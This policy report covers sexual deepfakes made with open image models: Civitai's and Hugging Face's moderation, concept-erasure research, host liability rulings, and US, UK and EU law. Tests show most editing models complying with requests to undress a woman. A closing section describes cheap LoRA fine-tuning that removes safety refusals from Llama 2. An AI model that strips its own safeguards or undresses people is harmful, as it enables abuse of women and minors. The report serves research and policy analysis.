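Civitai had more control over its own image generator, because prompts passed through its system. In late 2023, on the day 404 Media published an investigation of the site, Civitai began blocking prompts that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms. It also temporarily lost the ability to generate adult images, but soon told users that a new computing partner might restore it "as soon as tomorrow". These changes did not restrict people who ran downloaded models at home.

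The site enforced its ban on photorealistic models of children more actively. Hawkins and colleagues found no such models in their study. Civitai had told Thorn, a child-protection organization, that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for child sexual abuse material and was removing about 5 to 10 models a month. Its record on drawn material looks worse. Wagner and Cetinic found terms for sexualized depictions of young children in about 5.6% of popular models with readable training captions. Even so, Civitai's enforcement against photorealistic models of children suggests that it could also have searched for models of adult women, especially since uploaders had labelled tens of thousands of them "Celebrity".

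### How payment companies brought about a ban

Civitai tightened its rules in spring 2025 under pressure from its payment processors. It banned several kinds of extreme sexual content, stopped users from earning money with content showing real people, and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

Civitai lost its payment service despite these changes. According to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, the site announced in May that it would stop taking credit cards on the 23rd, so users could no longer buy Buzz or start new memberships.

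On 22 May 2025, Civitai announced that it was removing all models and images of real people, including harmless ones. In *Policy Update* (2025), it said it had to make the change that week to continue talks with "specialist payment partners". 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also referred to new rules in the United States and Europe. Those rules may also have influenced the decision.

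Payment companies could do this because Civitai depended on them for income. But they had no particular duty to base the ban on consent, and it covered models people had made of themselves as well as models of women who had never agreed to be depicted.

Other sites came under the same pressure. In July 2025 a competitor, Tensor.Art, announced that it would "temporarily" restrict pornographic models and models of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

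But Ghosh and colleagues, writing in 2026, still found sexual and non-sexual deepfakes on Civitai after the ban. The site had given uploaders a short time to retrieve their files before it deleted them, and users began organizing to save copies.

### Where the models went

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that by July 2025 Hugging Face held copies of more than 5,000 models of real people that had previously been on Civitai. Hawkins and colleagues had counted 34,439 such models on Civitai seven months earlier, so the ban made most of them harder to find in public. It is unknown how many survived in private collections.

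Hugging Face's written rules were stricter than Civitai's had been. They prohibited any content "published without the explicit consent of the people represented", sexual or not. But in December 2024 Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 models of real people there, and concluded that the company mostly waited for complaints before acting.

When journalists asked Hugging Face in 2025 about models of teenage celebrities, a spokesperson told them to report any such content. They sent the models' web addresses, and the company removed some of the models but not all, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Hugging Face executives had written in Teen Vogue that for deepfake pornography "responsibility lies with society as a whole".

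Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", web pages where anyone can run a model in a browser. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), Bouchaud and Semenzin of AI Forensics, a European non-profit, used a language model to read the code of nearly 500 popular Spaces for making or editing images and video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked the finished pictures, and none checked the prompts or the pictures users uploaded.

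The researchers could not tell from the code whether a model would refuse a request, so they tested the models behind nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave the models an artificial picture of a woman and a plain request to undress her, and seven complied. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

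Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces to see what people wanted from these tools. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they received 1,081 different requests, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were attempts to undress or sexualize a person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. In 6.7% of the sexual requests, the target was a minor.

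The researchers consider the 73% a minimum, because they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual use. It could also overstate the share of users making such requests. The researchers removed duplicate requests but, to protect privacy, recorded nothing that would identify a user, so one person who kept rewording a failed request would count several times. They also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people and how many were already AI-generated. The experiment does show that people often tried to use ordinary-looking editing tools on Hugging Face for sexual purposes.

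Hugging Face's reply became public mainly through the magazine WIRED, which reported that the company acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards and said it was working on the problem. The company also reportedly said that it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan results across the whole platform. In a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan cited WIRED's account, asked Hugging Face to explain it, and asked whether the company had tried such filtering or scanning.

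On 5 August, AI Forensics partly answered the company's statement in an update to its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) page. It had built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce NCII, and had used it to find Spaces that could. Hugging Face could therefore look for the worst tools without reading anyone's prompts. This does not refute the company's statement, because testing an app is different from monitoring everything its users do.

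### Do people still need to train a model?

Making a sexual deepfake of someone no longer requires training a LoRA, because an image editor can undress the person in a photograph by following a written instruction. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* dates the change to 2023, when a single photo and an internet connection became enough to target any woman.

A trained model is still useful because it learns a face from many angles and can place the person in entirely new scenes. People kept making these models after single-photo tools became common. In December 2024, 44% of Flux LoRAs on Civitai were meant to depict real people, according to Hawkins and colleagues. But that figure predates Civitai's ban and the editors AI Forensics tested, so demand for training may have fallen since.

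Shared models and image editors also seem to affect different people. The models on Civitai mostly depicted actresses, musicians and other women with many pictures online. Only 3.6% of the requests that Bouchaud and Semenzin collected involved a recognizable person. Part of this difference comes from where the researchers looked, since people on a public website are more likely to share a model of a celebrity than one of a classmate. But a classmate may have only one photo online, which is enough for an editor but too little for the usual LoRA training.

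## What can still be controlled once an image model's weights are public?

Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But making and spreading a deepfake or a style copy takes a training method, a base model that can learn the subject and, usually, a website for sharing the files. Companies, courts and legislatures have tried to intervene at each of these points.

### Withholding the method

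Google published the DreamBooth paper on 25 August 2022, three days after Stable Diffusion's public release. It kept the code private, citing possible misuse. Eleven days later, a programmer known on GitHub as XavierXiao released a version for Stable Diffusion.

The DreamBooth paper had already explained how to choose the rare word, what loss to minimize and roughly how long to train. The published code for textual inversion could already load a user's pictures, add noise and measure the denoising network's error. XavierXiao adapted that code to adjust Stable Diffusion's weights instead of a single embedding.

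Google also withheld the weights of Imagen, the model on which it had developed DreamBooth. This worked better than withholding the code because outsiders could not fine-tune Imagen on anyone's face, although they had little need to once Stable Diffusion was available. Withholding code might cause a longer delay when a method depends on private data or very expensive training, but DreamBooth required neither.

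### Removing things from the base model

A developer can leave unwanted material out of the training data, as Stability AI did with sexual images for Stable Diffusion 2.0. It can also try to delete a concept from a finished model, which takes much less computation than training a new one.

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) proposed an influential way to do this in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They keep a frozen copy of the model and retrain another copy. Whenever the prompt names the unwanted concept c, the retrained copy learns to produce this noise estimate:

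ε̂₀(zₜ, t) − η [ε̂₀(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂₀(zₜ, t)]

Here ε̂₀ is the frozen model's estimate, zₜ is the noisy picture and t is the noise level. The first term is the estimate without a prompt. The bracket is the change in the estimate when the prompt names the concept, and η sets how strongly to push in the opposite direction. After training, a prompt that names the concept steers the picture away from it.

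This changes how the model responds to a name, but the model may still be able to draw the thing. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of erasure methods and found that a model could often still produce a concept by other routes after it had stopped responding to the concept's name. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) showed that fine-tuning a model on unrelated pictures can accidentally bring erased concepts back.

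Filtering the training data limits what the model itself learns, but fine-tuning can supply the missing pictures later. Only one person has to do this, because everyone else can download the resulting LoRA, as happened with Greg Rutkowski's style.

Neither approach helps much with the faces of private people, which the base model never learned. A developer can make nudity harder to generate, but an abuser can still use photographs of the victim to train the face into the model. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning works too well for the developers of open models to prevent deepfakes completely.

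Some safeguards are separate from the weights. Stable Diffusion came with a "safety checker", a program that examines each finished picture and blocks it if it looks sexually explicit. AI Forensics found that the few Hugging Face apps that checked their output usually relied on it. Whether the checker runs is up to the operator on a website and the user on a home computer.

### Making the hosts responsible

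A hosting site can wait for complaints or ask for proof of consent before it publishes a model, and the law can make the site liable for what its users upload.

The usual approach, known as notice and takedown, is to wait for complaints, so the victim has to find the material first. In *Targeted and Ignored*, a study of how this works for finished images, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 46 women, about one in six of the women members, and four men to such material. The material counted included old search results and pages that merely placed a politician's portrait beside a link to a "nudifier", a tool for undressing people in photographs. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online.

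Search results can remain after a site is taken down. Searches for ten members still returned pages from CFAKE almost four months after authorities seized the site. Most of the 200 sites were also small and often based outside the EU, where the strictest duties of the EU's Digital Services Act do not apply. A downloaded LoRA is even harder to deal with because it leaves no public page for the victim to find.

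Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts require uploaders to provide evidence of consent before publishing a model of a real person, and ban repeat offenders. Banning repeat offenders could have an effect, since a small group of users made most of Civitai's models of real people. A consent rule would also let people share models of themselves, unlike Civitai's eventual ban on models of real people.

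But the host would have to check that the consent was genuine, which might mean collecting identity documents. Uploaders could also remove the name and the "Celebrity" tag, so the host would have to test suspicious files instead of relying on labels. Nobody has published a trial of such a system on a large model-sharing site, so its costs and error rates are unknown.

### The Ultraman rulings

Chinese courts have held a host liable for LoRAs that its users made. Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology ran a website where users could train LoRAs, share them and generate pictures. Some users trained LoRAs on pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and the company that held the rights in China sued.

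A Hangzhou court ruled against the website on 25 September 2024, and the appeal court did the same on 30 December, according to the law firm CMS. The website had argued that it only provided a neutral tool, that its user agreement warned against infringement and that it removed material after complaints. The courts found this insufficient and ordered the website to pay 30,000 yuan (about $4,100), a tenth of what the claimant wanted. It also had to delete the Ultraman LoRAs, stop offering them and take steps to prevent further infringement, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026).

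China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025) explains that the court held the website responsible because it should have known about these particular models and had failed to act. The court did not require the website to inspect every upload in advance. Ultraman was famous, and infringing pictures appeared on the homepage. The website also earned membership fees and rewarded users for publishing models. It blocked the material after the lawsuit began, which showed that it could have done so earlier.

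The court also reasoned that the host could foresee the infringement, because a LoRA trained on Ultraman reliably produces Ultraman, whereas a general image model's results usually vary too much for a host to predict. With the LoRA, other users could repeat the infringement as often as they liked.

A Shanghai court reached a different result on 3 November 2025, in a case about Medusa, a character from the Chinese series *Fights Break Sphere*. It held the user liable and cleared the platform, which had a complaint procedure and copyright terms in its user agreement. According to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), there was no evidence that the platform was at fault. The Hangzhou website had similar terms and procedures, so the outcomes seem to have depended on how visible the infringement was to the host.

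Both cases are about copyright in fictional characters, and neither binds courts outside China. But the argument about foreseeability would apply at least as well to a LoRA of a real woman. A site with a public "Celebrity" tag could hardly claim not to know what those models were for. It would be harder to show that the host should have foreseen sexual use, especially when the sample pictures were harmless.

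### Punishing people and banning tools

Legislatures have mostly targeted sexual deepfakes at three stages: sharing the image, making it, and supplying the tool. None of the main laws in the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU clearly prohibits someone from training a model of another person's face and keeping it at home.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, mainly restricts the sharing of images. Under the act, it is a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to do so. This includes realistic AI-generated images. For images of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors.

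Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required websites and apps that carry users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The request must concern an intimate image, and a LoRA file is not an image, so a victim probably cannot use this procedure against a model whose sample pictures show people fully clothed. The Act also does not punish someone for making a deepfake if they never share it or threaten to.

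The law in England and Wales goes further. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to intentionally create an intimate image of another adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one (Bailie 2026, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*). Using a home-trained LoRA to make such an image is therefore an offence even if nobody else sees it, but training the LoRA is not an offence by itself. Bailie reports that South Korea also punishes possessing or watching sexual deepfakes, with penalties of up to three years, and up to seven for making them.

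The UK has also created offences aimed at nudification tools. The offences fit an undressing app better than a LoRA of someone's face, which can also produce ordinary portraits. In October, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the offences. On 2 December, the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) asked what further action was needed.

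### How far does the EU ban reach?

On the same day, the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the prohibited practices in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

The ban applies to suppliers if a system is intended to make such images, or if it can foreseeably and repeatedly make them "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

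An undressing app clearly falls under the ban, but the regulation does not settle whether a general image model does when users can add a LoRA to it. Retraining a model sounds like a significant modification, whereas loading a LoRA someone else trained takes a few clicks. The regulation's introductory text mentions open-source releases only to say that a supplier's corrective measures should be reasonable given how it distributed the system. The European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

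The AI Act has an exception for systems published under an open-source licence, but it does not cover prohibited systems, according to Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024). A hobbyist who uploads a LoRA may still fall outside the ban for two other reasons. The file is only a component of an AI system, and the Act's definition of supplying a system to the market covers only supply in the course of a commercial activity. The ban applies much more clearly to a website that runs users' LoRAs on its own paid image generator.

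People who use AI at home are also largely outside the ban, although AI Forensics described it as covering users who create intimate images of real people. The ban on use applies to "deployers", and the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* leaves out anyone using a system for "a personal non-professional activity". Someone who trains a model privately and makes deepfakes with it is probably not breaking the AI Act, but may be breaking national criminal law.

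The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models also don't apply to most hobbyists. According to the CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, someone who modifies such a model may take on those duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training a LoRA on 20 pictures takes a tiny fraction of that.

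The Commission has begun with the companies that help people find these tools. On the first day of the ban, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*). A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but fines will be hard to collect because many of these sites operate from outside the EU. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to place duties on payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars as well, and to extend the rules to the misuse of open-weights models.

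### Should developers publish the weights at all?

Since every control applied after release has gaps, some people would rather keep risky weights from being published. Others think the benefits of openness outweigh the harm.

Open weights let researchers examine a model without the developer's permission. The tests of Glaze depended on this, because both its makers and its attackers had to fine-tune Stable Diffusion themselves. Small companies and individuals can build on a model they could not afford to train, which also limits the power of a few large developers. People can keep private pictures on their own computers, and nobody can suddenly withdraw the model or change its rules.

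Local control also makes misuse hard to stop. A company that runs a closed model can block a prompt, suspend an account or repair a safeguard for all users at once. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this for copies on other people's machines. People harmed by misuse, such as a woman whose colleague makes a deepfake of her, had no say in the release and may get nothing from it.

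A developer can first offer access to a model through a website, test what people do with it, and release the weights later or only to vetted researchers. Once the weights are public, though, the developer cannot go back to restricting access to them.

### Marginal risk

Much of this dispute is about what to compare a release's harms with. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond the harm people could already do with existing tools. People made sexual deepfakes before Stable Diffusion, so not all of those made with it count as harm that its release caused.

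*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to assess the risk an open model adds. An analyst first specifies who might do what to whom, then estimates how common that harm already is and how well existing defences work. The analyst then presents evidence of the added risk, assesses how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

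They applied this to the automated discovery of software flaws and judged the marginal risk of the open models then available to be low. For NCII, they judged it considerable, because image models had made convincing fakes much easier to produce and the defences were weak. For many other dangers, they found that existing studies had not made the comparison well enough to support a conclusion.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, used the same idea in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions in future. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be prepared to act. President Biden's executive order had asked for the report and limited its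 main subject to models with at least tens of billions of parameters. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about one billion, so such a threshold would have missed the model used to make many of the early deepfakes.

President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the government's AI Action Plan encouraged open models in July 2025, but neither resolved the question NTIA had left open.

The evidence on image models has grown since 2024, and it is mixed. The number of downloadable models of real people on Civitai supports the view that open weights added a new kind of harm by letting people make a reusable generator for one chosen person. But photo-editing tools that need only a single picture have since become common, so the extra harm from one more LoRA trainer may now be smaller.

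The result also depends on the baseline. If each release is compared only with the open models already available, each may seem to add little, even if together they add a great deal. A new release can still matter when older models are widely available. Flux came out two years after Stable Diffusion, yet Hawkins and colleagues think its better quality and easier fine-tuning contributed to the jump in celebrity models on Civitai in the month of its release, though the timing alone does not prove it.

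### Do the same lessons apply to language models?

Safeguards are also easy to remove from open language models. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used LoRA to retrain a version of Meta's Llama 2 that refused harmful requests. They reported that the retraining cost less than $200 and cut refusals to about 1% on two standard tests. Developers of open language models therefore cannot rely on refusals, just as Stability AI could not rely on its safety checker.

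Filtering the training data may work better for language models than for image models, at least for some dangers. An abuser can teach an image model a face from 20 photographs, but a language model cannot learn a difficult technical field from a few examples. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats before training. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. They could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering would not stop a user who already had the right documents or gave the model a search tool.

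A sexual deepfake is abusive as soon as someone makes or shares it, whereas a person with instructions for a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and skill. Authorities can intervene as the person tries to acquire each of these, though a biological weapon could do far more damage. Other harmful text, such as a scam message, can be used immediately, like an image.

Hobbyists could train Stable Diffusion on a gaming card, but the largest open language models need several data-centre GPUs. Most people who want to run or retrain one have to rent those machines, so cloud companies can refuse or report some misuse, which nobody could do with a LoRA trained at home. This control weakens as smaller language models, which already run on ordinary computers, become more capable.
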